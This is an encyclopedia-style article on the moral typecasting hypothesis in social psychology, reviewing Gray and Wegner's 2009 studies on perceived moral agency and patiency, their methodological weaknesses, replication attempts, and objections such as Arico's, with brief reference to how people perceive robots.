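# Moral typecasting of people and robots

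## Moral agents, moral patients and the idea of typecasting

Moral typecasting is a hypothesis in social psychology that the more an observer sees someone as a doer of right or wrong, the less they see that individual as open to harm or help. Likewise, someone who looks like a victim looks less capable of wrongdoing. Harvard psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed the hypothesis in *Moral Typecasting* (2009), a paper on how people judge other people. Researchers have since tested it on robots, and their results conflict. In some studies, people who see a robot as more of a wrongdoer also see it as more of a victim.

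A moral agent is an individual that can do right or wrong and so earn praise or blame. A moral patient is an individual whom others can wrong or benefit. Theft requires both an agent, the thief, and a patient, the owner. Gray and Wegner point out that a missing object nobody took is just lost, and that if the taking hurt nobody, the taker only acquired something. Charity also requires both, a giver who does good and a recipient who benefits.

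In the usual philosophical sense, an ordinary adult is both a moral agent and a moral patient, since someone who steals a bicycle can also have one stolen. A dog is only a patient on most views, because people can hurt it but few would blame it for much. Observers also treat agency and patiency as matters of degree. They hold an adult more responsible than a child for the same harm, and they tend to think the child is more vulnerable.

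Perceived moral agency and perceived moral patiency are the degrees to which an observer sees an entity as a moral agent or a moral patient, whether or not it is one. These perceptions can be wrong. If a man takes his own umbrella from a crowded stand, a bystander who thinks it belongs to someone else perceives a thief and a victim, although there is neither. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) work with perceptions in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* because nobody can inspect another mind directly, so moral judgment has to rely on the minds that people think they see. A finding that people see a robot as a victim therefore does not show whether anything can hurt it.

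### Two dimensions of mind

The hypothesis grew out of an earlier survey of which things people think have minds. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters in pairs. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a "sociable" robot named Kismet, which responded to people with its gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling.

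Each survey asked a single question, repeated for all 78 possible pairs of characters. Eighteen surveys asked about a mental capacity, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain. Another six asked for a personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys.

The researchers analyzed the average ratings with factor analysis, a technique for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated ratings. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variance. One, which they called experience, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other, agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

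Agency in this sense is broader than moral agency. It includes memory, for example, and people don't blame someone just for remembering a telephone number. But the two are closely related. The survey defined "morality" as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing, and that item had a loading of .93 on the agency dimension (a loading is roughly the correlation between an item and a dimension), second only to self-control.

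Adults scored high on both dimensions. The infant and the animals were rated as having experience but little agency, and God as having much agency but little experience. Gray and Wegner later grouped the robot with God, as an agent with little experience, though *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* describes the robot's agency in that study as only moderate.

The personal judgments connect agency and experience to morality. In one survey, respondents supposed that two characters had each caused a person's death and picked the one more deserving of punishment. Across the 13 characters, their answers correlated at .82 with agency and .22 with experience. In another survey, respondents picked the character it would be more painful to harm, and their answers correlated at .85 with experience and .26 with agency. Gray and colleagues concluded that agency goes with responsibility, and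 experience with rights and privileges. With only 13 data points, one unusual character could change these correlations considerably, but both gaps are wide and statistically significant. On this evidence, people should see a robot like Kismet as somewhat deserving of punishment but hardly capable of being wronged.

Some judgments were related to both experience and agency. Respondents liked a character more, and were keener to save it from destruction or make it happy, when it had more of either. People seem to value minds in general as well as sort them by kind.

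### From one act to a whole person

Nothing so far implies typecasting, because a character can be high on both dimensions of the map, as adults are. Gray and Wegner instead derived the inverse relation from the structure of moral acts.

The idea of moral typecasting starts from the claim that people understand a moral act as one party, the agent, doing something to another, the patient. This mental template is called the moral dyad. Firing a rifle is a very different act depending on whether the target is a tin can, a duck, a kitten or a schoolyard, even though nothing else changes.

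The two roles in the dyad, agent and patient, also exclude each other. Stealing, hitting and rescuing are asymmetrical, like dominance, in that if A dominates B, then B does not dominate A. Other relations are symmetrical, so if A belongs with B, then B belongs with A. Gray, Young and Waytz ask the reader to imagine a theft in which the thief and the victim are the same person, which would only be somebody taking money out of his own wallet.

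Suicide looks like a counterexample, since the same person causes and suffers the harm. They reply that observers still split the roles, seeing the bereaved family as the victims or blaming whoever drove the person to it. This reply is a bit convenient, because a theorist looking for a second party can find one for almost any act. Gray and Wegner make a more modest claim, which is enough for the argument. They grant that people can help or harm themselves, and say only that the prototypical cases, such as stealing, killing and aiding, involve two people.

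In the last step, observers extend the role from the act to the person. Someone who has watched a woman rob a shopkeeper still sees her as an agent a week later, so if she slips on the ice, her pain seems milder than another person's would. The shopkeeper remains a patient in the observer's eyes, so he seems less to blame if he later cheats on his taxes. The word "typecasting" comes from the film industry, and Gray, Young and Waytz use the example of Leonard Nimoy, who played the unemotional Spock in *Star Trek*. Audiences assumed that Nimoy was as rational as Spock and had trouble accepting him in any other part.

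This step does not follow from the ones before it. Even if nobody can be both thief and victim in the same theft, the same person can be a thief on Monday and a victim on Tuesday. Gray and Wegner write only that the division of roles "is likely to extend" to how people perceive persons in general, a hypothesis they tested in seven studies.

Some older findings fit the typecasting hypothesis. People readily help a victim of circumstances and are slower to help someone responsible for his own plight. They also hold sick people less responsible for their actions. But other explanations fit both findings too. Illness can take away a person's control over his actions, so an observer who excuses him on that ground may be judging the case correctly.

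The prediction covers heroes as well as villains. According to Gray and Wegner, Hitler and Gandhi are both hard to picture as vulnerable, whereas Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, is hard to hold responsible for anything. Typecasting therefore differs from a lack of sympathy for people one dislikes, because it predicts that observers will underrate a saint's pain and pleasure too. It also predicts that a moral patient will get less blame for bad deeds and less praise for good ones.

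### Dyadic completion concerns the other party

The moral dyad also supports the prediction that people tend to infer a patient when they see an agent, and an agent when they see a patient. This tendency is called dyadic completion. Gray, Young and Waytz compare it to the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three notched discs in which viewers see a triangle that isn't drawn. In one of their examples, from medieval France, people found a pig next to a dead child. They saw a victim and inferred that the pig was the culprit, so they put it on trial and hanged it.

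Suppose a passer-by finds a woman weeping over an empty handbag. If he looks around for a thief, he is completing the dyad. If he also finds it harder to believe that she would steal, he is typecasting her. In Gray, Young and Waytz's terms, the dyad "compels" him to infer a thief and "constrains" how he sees the woman.

Completion and typecasting are easy to confuse in a set of results because they have opposite signs. Completion predicts that people who perceive more agency in one party will perceive more patiency in the other, while typecasting predicts that perceiving more of either in one individual will mean perceiving less of the other in that same individual. Suppose a man kicks a robot, and observers see more suffering in the robot and assign more blame. Completion predicts that they will blame the man, so the result bears on typecasting only if they blame the robot.

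### Why separable dimensions can still be opposed

The 2007 survey seems to conflict with typecasting. Its two dimensions were orthogonal (uncorrelated) across the 13 characters, while typecasting implies a negative correlation. Gray and Wegner answer that orthogonality shows only that either quality can vary without the other, not that the two are independent whenever people make moral judgments.

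The survey used a kind of factor analysis that forces its dimensions to be uncorrelated, so the zero correlation between them came from the method rather than from the respondents' answers.

Gray and Wegner add that one can rotate the axes by 45 degrees. On a graph of the characters, experience increases to the right and agency increases upward. Rotating the axes leaves the points in place, but one axis now runs from bottom left to top right and measures how much mind an entity has overall, with the dead woman near the bottom and the adults near the top. The other runs from bottom right to top left, with the infant and the dog at one end and God at the other. It measures agent versus patient, and moving along it toward God means gaining agency and losing experience. Both pairs of axes describe the same points equally well.

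The rotation shows that the survey is compatible with typecasting, but not that people use the agent-versus-patient axis when they judge someone. In the 2007 data, all 18 capacities loaded positively on both experience and agency, so a character rated high on one capacity tended to be rated high on the others. The loadings in the supplement by Gray and colleagues imply that the "how much mind" axis accounts for about 88% of the variance in the ratings and the "agent versus patient" axis for about 8%. Whether a second dimension is needed at all is still disputed, and *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (2022) argues for a single dimension.

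But the relationship between agency and experience depends heavily on which characters are compared. A set that runs from a corpse to a healthy adult will bring out differences in how much mind there is. Without the dead woman and the adults, the remaining characters (the infant, the dog, the robot and God) show less experience the more agency they have. Gray, Young and Waytz similarly limit the claim, treating the two dimensions as independent in general but possibly opposed "within a moral context", where observers sort people into moral agents and moral patients.

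### Three meanings of "inverse relation"

An inverse relation between perceived moral agency and perceived moral patiency can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Typecasting can mean a correlation across entities. A researcher averages everybody's ratings of each target, so that God is one data point and the dog another, and tests whether targets with more perceived agency have less perceived patiency. The 2007 survey allows this kind of analysis. Each survey covered a single capacity, and 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys, so most respondents must have completed only one. There was therefore no way to check whether a person who saw more agency in the robot also saw more experience in it.

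That check would concern a correlation across observers who all judge the same entity, with each person as a data point. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* notes that people vary in how much agency and experience they see in the same robot, and Republicans in the 2007 sample credited Kismet with less agency than Democrats did. These differences between observers may not fall along the same dimensions as differences between entities. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024), participants rated one robot on the capacities from the 2007 list. In the first experiment, their ratings fell into three groups: experience, agency, and a third made up of emotion understanding and morality. Two dimensions emerged only when the researchers set the analysis to find two, and 13 of the items then loaded on experience and five on agency.

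Finally, it can mean that changing one perception changes the other. To test this, a researcher gives some participants a reason to see the target as more of an agent, for example by describing a good or bad deed, and measures whether they see the target as less of a patient than other participants do.

Ratings of moral agency and moral patiency can be positively correlated across observers even when typecasting occurs. Suppose that one observer rates a robot 6 out of 10 for both, while a sceptic rates it 2 for both. They then learn that the robot pulled a child out of a pond, and each raises the agency rating by one point and lowers the patiency rating by one. The first observer's ratings are now 7 and 5, and the sceptic's are 3 and 1. A survey of the two would still find a positive correlation, although the rescue changed both observers' ratings in the way typecasting predicts. Typecasting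 is closest to a causal claim about what happens in an observer's mind when someone takes on a moral role, so a correlation of either kind is only indirect evidence for or against it.

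## The seven studies that proposed moral typecasting

Gray and Wegner tested typecasting with experiments and with correlations across a range of characters. The seven studies contain eleven surveys, and just under 800 people took part. The researchers approached them on and near a university campus, in dining halls, shopping centers and train stations, and offered a candy bar to anyone whose survey took more than a minute. Most of the surveys asked participants to judge short scenarios, called vignettes.

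### Children and disabled adults

In Study 1a, 69 people saw pictures of two characters, Sam and Roger, each either 5 or 25 years old. Sam pushed a tray of glasses off a table, and a shard cut Roger's leg. Participants rated how responsible Sam was, how intentional his behavior was and how much pain Roger felt. They held the five-year-old Sam less responsible than the adult Sam and thought his behavior less intentional. They also thought the five-year-old Roger felt more pain than the adult Roger.

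Age therefore moved the two perceptions in opposite directions. But nobody rated the same person on both, because Sam was always the agent and Roger always the victim. Most people also already see children this way, so a theory of moral roles is not needed to explain the results. Gray and Wegner themselves describe the pain result as common sense. Klein and colleagues (2018) did replicate the responsibility result in *Many Labs 2*, with a slightly larger effect than Gray and Wegner found.

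Study 1b compared two grown men, and each of its 60 participants read about only one of them. Matthew had a severe intellectual disability and the mental functioning of an eight-year-old, although with training he could learn even complex tasks. Chris was an ordinary man in his twenties with "many memories, some happy and some sad". Participants then judged the man for four deeds: killing a man and stealing a painting on the orders of a mafia boss, and defusing a bomb and rescuing some hostages on the orders of a police sergeant. The study included the orders to keep the responsibility ratings from bunching at the top of the scale.

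Participants rated Chris's agency, which combined responsibility and intention, at an average of 5.54 out of 7, and Matthew's at 4.25. They rated Matthew's capacity to feel pain and pleasure at 5.83, and Chris's at 4.28. These gaps are large, even though no participant compared the two men.

The study also gave the first sign that it makes no difference whether the deeds are good or bad. People who held a man more responsible for the killing and the theft also held him more responsible for the rescues (r = .75), and those who thought he could feel more pain thought he could feel more pleasure too (r = .88).

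Matthew's lower agency score is no surprise, since people commonly excuse someone because of an intellectual disability. His higher score for feeling is more interesting, because nothing in his description says that he feels more than other people do. Chris's average of 4.28 is odd, because it is close to neutral on the statement that a healthy young man "can experience pain", which hardly anyone doubts. Participants were probably answering some other question, such as how sensitive Chris is compared with most people.

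### Saints, killers and orphans

Children and disabled adults have less moral agency than an ordinary adult. In Study 2, Gray and Wegner tested whether typecasting also holds for people with unusually high moral agency by having 38 people judge 14 targets. Three were good agents (Mother Teresa, the Dalai Lama and Martin Luther King Jr.) and three were bad ones (Hitler, Osama bin Laden and the serial killer Ted Bundy). Another three were patients: an orphan, a victim of date rape and a man with Down's syndrome. The remaining five were meant to be neutral. They were a high school teacher, a radiology technician, a network administrator and two celebrities, Britney Spears and Prince Harry, who were included so that fame alone could not produce the result.

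Participants imagined each target stepping barefoot on a piece of glass hidden in a carpet. They rated how much it would hurt the target by circling a cartoon face on a pain scale from children's nursing. They also rated how easy it would be to take advantage of the target, how much the target thinks before acting, and how much blame or praise the target deserves for his or her actions in life.

The blame-praise scale ran from 1 (extreme blame) to 7 (extreme praise), with 4 for neither. Gray and Wegner turned each rating into an agency score by taking its distance from the midpoint:

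agency = |rating − 4|

Suppose a participant gives Mother Teresa a 7, Hitler a 1 and the network administrator a 4. Mother Teresa's agency score is |7 − 4| = 3, Hitler's is |1 − 4| = 3, and the network administrator's is 0. Hitler and Mother Teresa are at opposite ends of the original scale but have the same agency score. Bin Laden also gets the same agency score from a participant who considers him a hero as from one who considers him a villain.

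With this scoring, the hypothesis doesn't depend on valence (whether a deed is good or bad). Typecasting predicts that judged pain, plotted against the original blame-praise ratings, will be highest in the middle and lower toward both ends. If participants merely withheld sympathy from people they disliked, judged pain would rise from blame to praise, with little for Hitler and plenty for Mother Teresa.

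When ratings were averaged over participants, the agency score and judged pain correlated at r = −.67 across the 14 targets. The correlation was −.64 without the three bad agents and −.66 without the three good ones. Gray and Wegner got similar results when they computed the correlations within each participant and then averaged them. In a second version, participants estimated how long each target could keep a hand in ice water, and the correlation between agency and sensitivity to pain was −.78.

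A correlation over 14 data points is imprecise. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval around −.67 runs from about −.22 to −.89, so the real relation could be weak or very strong. The study also had two measures of agency and two of patiency, but the paper gives only one of the four possible correlations between them, the one between blame or praise and pain.

Even without the bad agents, the correlation also doesn't show whether people think saints feel less pain than neutral people do. The other eight remaining targets are patients and neutral people. The correlation would still be negative if participants thought that Mother Teresa and the high school teacher felt the same pain and that the orphan felt more.

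A deeper problem with the agency score is that it measures how remarkable someone's moral record is, not how able they are to do right and wrong. A radiology technician about whom participants know nothing will score near zero, though he is as able to do right and wrong as Martin Luther King was. People with remarkable moral records usually stand out in other ways too. Hitler and bin Laden led violent movements, and Mother Teresa was famous for a life of hardship, so participants had reasons unrelated to moral roles to think them tough. Arico (2012), in *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting*, attributes the differences that Gray and Wegner report to confounding features of this kind.

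### Two men and a cup of scalding coffee

To avoid confounding differences between characters, Gray and Wegner invented two men, Michael and Jeffrey, who were alike except in one respect. They used the pair in Studies 3, 4 and 5. Participants answered questions about the two men on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Michael") to 7 ("Definitely Jeffrey"), with 4 for "Can't decide".

Study 3a changed patiency and measured agency. Its 78 participants read that Michael was genetically sensitive to pain and that Jeffrey was less sensitive. The description mentioned only pain, but participants also expected Michael to enjoy a massage more, so they seem to have assumed he felt everything more strongly. In the story, the two men then stole a car together, and participants held Jeffrey slightly more responsible.

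Studies 3b (50 participants) and 3c (42 participants) went in the other direction. In 3b, both men work for a company whose new chief executive plans to scrap its environmentally friendly policies for profit. Jeffrey walks out of a meeting in protest, and Michael follows. Participants gave Jeffrey most of the praise (an average of 6.28). In 3c, the two men try to bring in polluting policies at the same company. Jeffrey takes the lead and fires an employee who disagrees, while Michael goes along in a smaller role. Participants gave Jeffrey more of the blame (5.24).

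In both stories, scalding coffee then spills on the two men, and participants said which man felt more pain. They leaned toward Michael whether Jeffrey had led a protest or a polluting scheme, as typecasting predicts.

Gray and Wegner add that the polluting story seems to contradict the just world hypothesis, the idea that people believe others get what they deserve. If participants wanted the world to be just, they should have given the worse man more pain.

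These experiments are the paper's best evidence that each perception can affect the other, because participants knew only what the researchers told them about the two men. But Jeffrey is the leader in both office stories and Michael is the follower. A man who stands up to his boss or fires someone may simply seem tougher than one who tags along.

### Moral agency and general agency

Gray and Wegner ran two studies to address this difficulty. The rival explanation was general agency, meaning how powerful, determined or influential a person is, whether or not he does anything right or wrong. If weak people seem sensitive and strong people seem hardy, that alone could produce the results, regardless of morality.

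The analysis of Study 4a covered 103 people, each of whom read one of two stories in which Jeffrey has the same influence over Michael. In the moral story, Jeffrey gets Michael to leave a restaurant with him without paying. In the other, he gets Michael to book a particular set of flights for a business trip. Participants saw Jeffrey as more intentional than Michael to about the same degree in both stories (5.51 and 5.30). In both stories, each man then trips and scrapes his hands on the sidewalk. Participants who read the restaurant story thought Michael felt more pain than Jeffrey, and those who read the flight story saw no difference.

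Study 4b separated general agency from moral agency. Michael is now the head of a large software company who worked his way up from the mail room. Jeffrey works in a nursing home and is secretly a psychopath who enjoys hurting people, and especially animals. Thirty people rated Michael as more powerful, determined, daring and dominant, and Jeffrey as more capable of evil. Another 35 people read that both men are out walking one night while an evil murderer is on the loose, and guessed which man was more likely to become the victim. They picked Michael, who had more general agency but less moral agency.

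The murder question has the advantage of measuring patiency without asking about pain. But participants could pick Michael for reasons unrelated to typecasting. They could think that a psychopath would be dangerous to attack, or that a rich executive would be worth robbing. Some must also have suspected that Jeffrey was the murderer.

Studies 4a and 4b also each leave another explanation open. In the protest story, participants have no reason to dislike Jeffrey, but he is bolder than Michael, which could explain the difference. In the restaurant story, influence cannot explain the difference, because Jeffrey had just as much when booking flights, but he is now the worse man, so participants may care less about his scraped hands. Gray and Wegner did not run the version that would exclude both explanations, in which Jeffrey talks Michael into a good deed in one story and something morally neutral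 in the other.

Gray and Wegner write that it would be surprising if these judgments had nothing to do with how strong or weak someone seems in general. They claim only that moral agency has an effect of its own.

### From one deed to the next

The argument for typecasting depends on observers carrying a role over from the act to the person, and Study 5 tests whether they do. Its 101 participants read about Jeffrey and Michael, who are competing for a promotion until Jeffrey hides a vial of cocaine in Michael's desk and gets him fired. As expected, participants rated both Jeffrey's blame (4.88 out of 5) and Michael's sadness (4.70) very high.

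Participants then judged each man in two unrelated incidents. Gray and Wegner report that participants blamed Michael less than Jeffrey for short-changing a waitress, and thought Michael felt more pain than Jeffrey from tripping and scraping his hands.

According to the paper, participants in this study answered on the same scale as in Study 3. On that scale, the printed averages of 3.76 for blame and 4.27 for pain would mean the opposite of what Gray and Wegner conclude. The averages match the text only if the ends of the scale were reversed in this study, and the table is based on that assumption.

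| Study | Difference between the men | Question | Average answer leans toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | Michael is more sensitive to pain | Who is more responsible for the car theft? | Jeffrey, by 0.41 |
| 3b | Jeffrey leads a protest | Who feels more pain from the coffee? | Michael, by 0.84 |
| 3c | Jeffrey leads a polluting scheme | Who feels more pain from the coffee? | Michael, by 0.36 |
| 4a | Jeffrey gets Michael to leave without paying | Who feels more pain from scraped hands? | Michael, by 0.53 |
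| 4a | Jeffrey gets Michael to book certain flights | Who feels more pain from scraped hands? | Jeffrey, by 0.09 (not significant) |
| 4b | Michael is a chief executive, Jeffrey a secret psychopath | Who is more likely to be murdered? | Michael, by 1.23 |
| 5 | Jeffrey got Michael fired | Who deserves more blame for short-changing the waitress? | Jeffrey, by 0.24 |
| 5 | Jeffrey got Michael fired | Who feels more pain from scraped hands? | Michael, by 0.27 |

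An answer on this scale can lie up to 3 points from the midpoint, and most of the averages lie within 1 point of it. If two thirds of a group couldn't decide and one third leaned one step toward Michael, the average would be 0.33 points from the midpoint, about as far as in the polluting story. The real answers varied more than that, and some participants surely leaned the other way. The significant shifts range from about 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium.

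The smallest of them are in Study 5, where the theory depends on them most. The blame result in that study also has a simpler explanation. A man who plants cocaine on a colleague has shown that he is dishonest, so people have good reason to think worse of him when he cheats a waitress. Michael has just lost his job, which some people would count as an excuse.

### A stranger on a train

Study 6 tests dyadic completion, the other half of the theory. It pairs a neutral person with either a moral agent or a moral patient, and nothing has happened between the two.

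The neutral person was David, a high school science teacher. The 76 participants saw his picture and description beside those of someone called Alex. Some read that Alex was a Red Cross pilot and former army medic who had won a medal and had probably saved hundreds of lives. The others read that he was an eleven-year-old whose parents had died in a car crash, and who was traveling alone to an orphanage because his grandmother had fallen ill. In the story, David and Alex are sharing a train cabin when terrorists board the train and decide to torture everyone. The passengers eventually revolt and overthrow the terrorists. Participants rated, on four-point scales, how much torture David and Alex could each withstand and how responsible each was for the revolt.

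Participants rated David's responsibility for the revolt at 2.46 on average when he sat with the orphan and 2.07 when he sat with the pilot. His sensitivity to pain, measured by reverse-scoring how much torture he could withstand, averaged 1.54 with the orphan and 2.07 with the pilot. Participants therefore saw the same teacher as more of an agent and less of a patient when his companion was a frightened child, as completion predicts.

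Gray and Wegner call this a moral contrast effect and compare it to contrast effects in ordinary perception. Based on this effect, they advise anyone who wants to look benevolent to stand near a victim and smile.

Ordinary contrast may fully explain the result, though. Almost any adult looks hardy next to an eleven-year-old and ordinary next to a decorated medic. Somebody also had to start the passengers' revolt, and participants who ruled out the child had one fewer candidate besides David. To show that moral roles matter, the study would have needed companions who differed in strength but not in morality, such as a weightlifter and a man with a bad back.

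### Pain for the saints

Study 7, the best known and strangest of the seven, tests whether people act on these perceptions when they hand out pleasure and pain. Gray and Wegner introduce it with the example of an ice cream parlor that has enough left for one cone when a man and a child walk in separately. Most people would give the cone to the child, who would enjoy it more. If the ice cream tasted awful, they would give it to the man, who would mind it less. Typecasting puts moral agents in the man's position, so it predicts that people will give saints more pain and less pleasure than they give a stranger.

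Participants imagined a drug, Salinex, whose only effect was a few minutes of pain or, in the other version, a few minutes of pleasure. They divided three tablets between the two people in each of the 21 possible pairs of seven targets: the Dalai Lama, Mother Teresa, a high school teacher, a radiology technician, an orphan, a victim of date rape and Ted Bundy. The analysis covered 82 participants.

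Participants gave Bundy the most pain, followed by the two saints, the two neutral targets and the two victims. The order was reversed for pleasure. They gave the saints significantly more pain and much less pleasure than the teacher and the technician. One participant reasoned that the Dalai Lama could put up with the pain because of everything he had done in his life. Some participants laughed nervously as they gave out the tablets.

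Bundy's share of the pain is weak evidence for typecasting, since people may simply want a serial killer to suffer. Neither dislike nor the wish for a just world can explain why the saints were given more pain than a radiology technician. In this study Gray and Wegner compare good agents with neutral people directly, which the correlations in Study 2 did not do. They also point out that nobody wants to be the person who hurts an elderly nun, so participants' urge to look good should have worked against the result.

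But the instructions pushed participants toward it. They ended with a reminder to "keep in mind that some people may be more sensitive to pain" (or to pleasure) than others, which nearly told participants to divide the tablets by sensitivity. Gray and Wegner acknowledge that they designed the study to highlight patiency, and leave open how much people would think of it unprompted. Participants also had three tablets to divide between two people, so they could not treat Mother Teresa and the technician equally, and any slight reason to favor one could decide where the extra tablet went.

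The saints may have fared worse for another reason. Someone who believes that Mother Teresa would have taken the pain herself to spare a stranger, and given up her pleasure too, may divide the tablets as she would have wanted, without discounting her suffering. The remark about the Dalai Lama fits typecasting better, but a single remark is weak evidence.

### Comparison and pain

Six of the eleven surveys asked participants to compare Michael with Jeffrey, and the survey about the tablets also asked them to compare two people. Gray and Wegner chose this method because it picks up small effects. They report that some of the effects were harder to detect in pretests without the comparison. This matters because in ordinary life people mostly judge a wrongdoer or a victim without comparing him to a nearly identical man.

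Asking participants to compare two people might even create an inverse relation where there was none. Someone who has just chosen Jeffrey for praise may choose Michael on the next question for the sake of balance. Study 4a provides some evidence against this, because participants who read about the flights also picked Jeffrey when asked about intention and did not then shift toward Michael when asked about pain.

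Study 1b was the only study in which each participant read about one person alone and rated him on both agency and patiency. It varied whether that person had an intellectual disability. The paper has no experiment in which people learn of someone's good or bad deed and then judge that person without another person presented alongside.

The second recurring choice was to measure patiency mostly as pain. Participants judged the pain of a cut, hot coffee and scraped hands, and they estimated how long someone could stand ice water or torture. But someone can endure pain and still feel all of it. Being a moral patient also involves more than pain, since stealing from Jeffrey would wrong him just as much if he barely noticed a burn. No survey asked whether it would be worse to harm one man than the other. The likely murder victim in Study 4b and the question in Study 2 about how easily someone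 could take advantage of a target come closest to measuring patiency in a wider sense.

The measures of agency were also narrow, covering mainly intention, responsibility, blame and praise. Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016) object in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* that this leaves out most of what agency includes, such as planning and self-control.

Gray and Wegner also note that they measured judgments of imaginary scenes, not what people do or feel when someone is really hurt. They worry about demand, the tendency of participants to guess what an experimenter hopes to find and supply it, because guessing is easy when a survey asks openly about blame and pain. They think demand could well explain the results with children but could hardly explain those with Mother Teresa, since few people would guess that a psychologist wants them to hurt her. They also call for a fuller test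 of whether good and bad deeds really have the same effect.

The samples were small. Xiao, in *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, calls the studies underpowered, meaning that they had too few participants to detect effects of this size reliably. Several results are only just statistically significant, with p-values between .03 and .05: the coffee in the polluting story, the difference between the restaurant and the flights, the scraped hands in Study 5 and David's part in the revolt. But the results repeatedly matched the hypothesis's predictions, with different stories and in both directions, and typecasting is a reasonable explanation of that pattern. The studies provide good evidence of a modest tendency when people compare two characters, but much weaker evidence of a general rule about how people see each other.

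The claim nevertheless became stronger. In 2009 Gray and Wegner left open whether agency and patiency are opposite ends of one dimension or separate categories, and suggested that they might be distinct but overlapping. Three years later, in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray and colleagues wrote that people see moral agents as "incapable of being a moral patient". They compared people to Necker cubes, line drawings that can seem to face either of two ways but never both at once. The participants in 2009, however, assumed that scalding coffee would hurt Jeffrey, and on average they thought it would hurt Michael a little more.

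## Replications and rival findings with human targets

Other researchers seem to have repeated only one of Gray and Wegner's eleven surveys from 2009. An online atlas of replications kept by FORRT, an open-science organization, lists one replication of their work, from *Many Labs 2*. In that project, Klein and colleagues reran more than two dozen psychology findings, most of them on thousands of people. For typecasting they picked Study 1a, in which a man or a small child knocks over a tray of glasses and hurts the other.

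The 8,002 participants rated the man's responsibility at 5.41 out of 7 on average, and the child's at 3.77. The gap is 0.95 standard deviations (Cohen's d), slightly more than the 0.80 that Gray and Wegner found. This means there is about a three in four chance that a randomly chosen participant who judged the man gave a higher rating than one who judged the child.

A replication like this can easily fail. In an earlier study by other researchers, people who copied out a story about sabotaging a coworker found cleaning products more desirable than people who copied out a story about helping one (d = 1.02). Klein and colleagues repeated that study with 7,001 participants and found no difference (d = 0.00).

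Still, the responsibility result is weak evidence about typecasting. It covers only the agency half of the hypothesis, and people excuse small children whether or not moral roles affect how they see them.

Klein and colleagues mainly tested responsibility, but they also asked about pain, and both findings from Study 1a replicated. Participants thought the child felt more pain than the man (5.44 against 4.66), a gap of 0.62 standard deviations, down from 0.85 in 2009.

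Study 1a also changes the victim whenever it changes the perpetrator, because either the man hurts the child or the child hurts the man. Participants who judged the man's responsibility had therefore just read about an injured child. This may have made them judge him more harshly, and a larger sample doesn't remove that problem.

### A larger replication without results

Qinyu Xiao and his supervisor Gilad Feldman planned a fuller test in Hong Kong. Xiao's *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect* describes three studies (five sub-studies in all) that repeat Gray and Wegner's work with larger samples and add an extension. In a registered report, a journal reviews and provisionally accepts the plan before the researchers collect any data, so they can't quietly drop a disappointing result.

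Xiao had several complaints about the original studies besides their size. Participants often answered only one question about each perception, which he thought unsuitable for the statistical tests that Gray and Wegner used, so he added other measures and rating scales. He also thought Gray and Wegner had not properly tested whether good and bad deeds have the same effect, so he added conditions to test this. He wanted to include groups as well as individuals, and to combine the results in a small meta-analysis.

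Xiao and Feldman do not appear to have published any results. Their abstract has blanks for the sample size and findings, and Xiao noted that data collection would start only after a journal had provisionally accepted the plan. He moved to Vienna in 2022, and the University of Vienna's page *Qinyu Xiao, B.A. M.Phil.* lists six publications, none of them about typecasting. The project may have stalled, so the lack of results is not evidence against the hypothesis. But it leaves the more surprising findings, such as people assigning extra pain to saints, dependent on the original small samples.

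### Arico's objections and a defense of the dyad

The philosopher Adam Arico raised objections that a larger sample would not answer. Arico argues that the moral dyad is far too narrow a definition both of morality and of how people think about it. For example, many people consider it wrong to burn a flag, though the act has no obvious victim. If much moral judgment involves no patient, people have less reason to sort each other into agents and patients.

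Gray and Schein (2012), in *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies*, defend the dyad against this kind of objection, though they do not cite Arico's paper, which appeared in the same journal volume. They argue that people think in typical examples rather than strict definitions. Most people picture a bird as small, feathered and able to fly, even though some birds, such as penguins, don't fit that picture. In the same way, they argue, people picture an immoral act as somebody intentionally making somebody else suffer. When researchers asked Americans and Indians to name an immoral act, most named one with an obvious victim, such as murder.

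Gray and Schein add that typical cases affect how people see unusual ones. Someone who reads about a newly discovered bird with scales and teeth will probably still picture it without them. Likewise, the more immoral people think an act like flag burning is, the more they tend to think it has a victim. Gray and Schein think a researcher who calls such an act victimless is only reporting a personal perception.

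Treating one agent and one patient as the typical pattern is a good answer to the complaint that the dyad leaves out flag burning, but it weakens the case for typecasting. People can then see a man as both agent and patient, just as they can accept a bird that doesn't fly. The flag-burning evidence also concerns dyadic completion, in which people infer the other party to an act. People who find a victim for the flag burner may or may not think that he would feel less pain than others would if he burned his own hand.

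Arico also argues that the data don't show that perceptions of agency and patiency exclude each other, or that one affects the other. He is right about exclusion, because the participants who compared Michael and Jeffrey mostly leaned only slightly toward one man.

His objection about causes is weaker, at least in one direction. Participants who learned only that Michael was more sensitive to pain held Jeffrey slightly more responsible for the car theft. In the other direction, people infer character as well as moral roles from deeds. A man who fires an employee for disagreeing with him seems callous, and people may expect a callous man to feel less. Khamitov and colleagues also raise this possibility and credit Arico with a similar argument.

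### The dehumanization account

Research on dehumanization offers a rival account of how people see wrongdoers. Dehumanization means denying that someone has human mental qualities, which the psychologist Nick Haslam divides into two sets. Human uniqueness covers what people think separates humans from animals, such as rationality, refinement and self-restraint. Human nature covers what they think separates humans from machines, such as warmth, emotion and depth. People can deny a wrongdoer both sets, calling him an animal and a cold machine.

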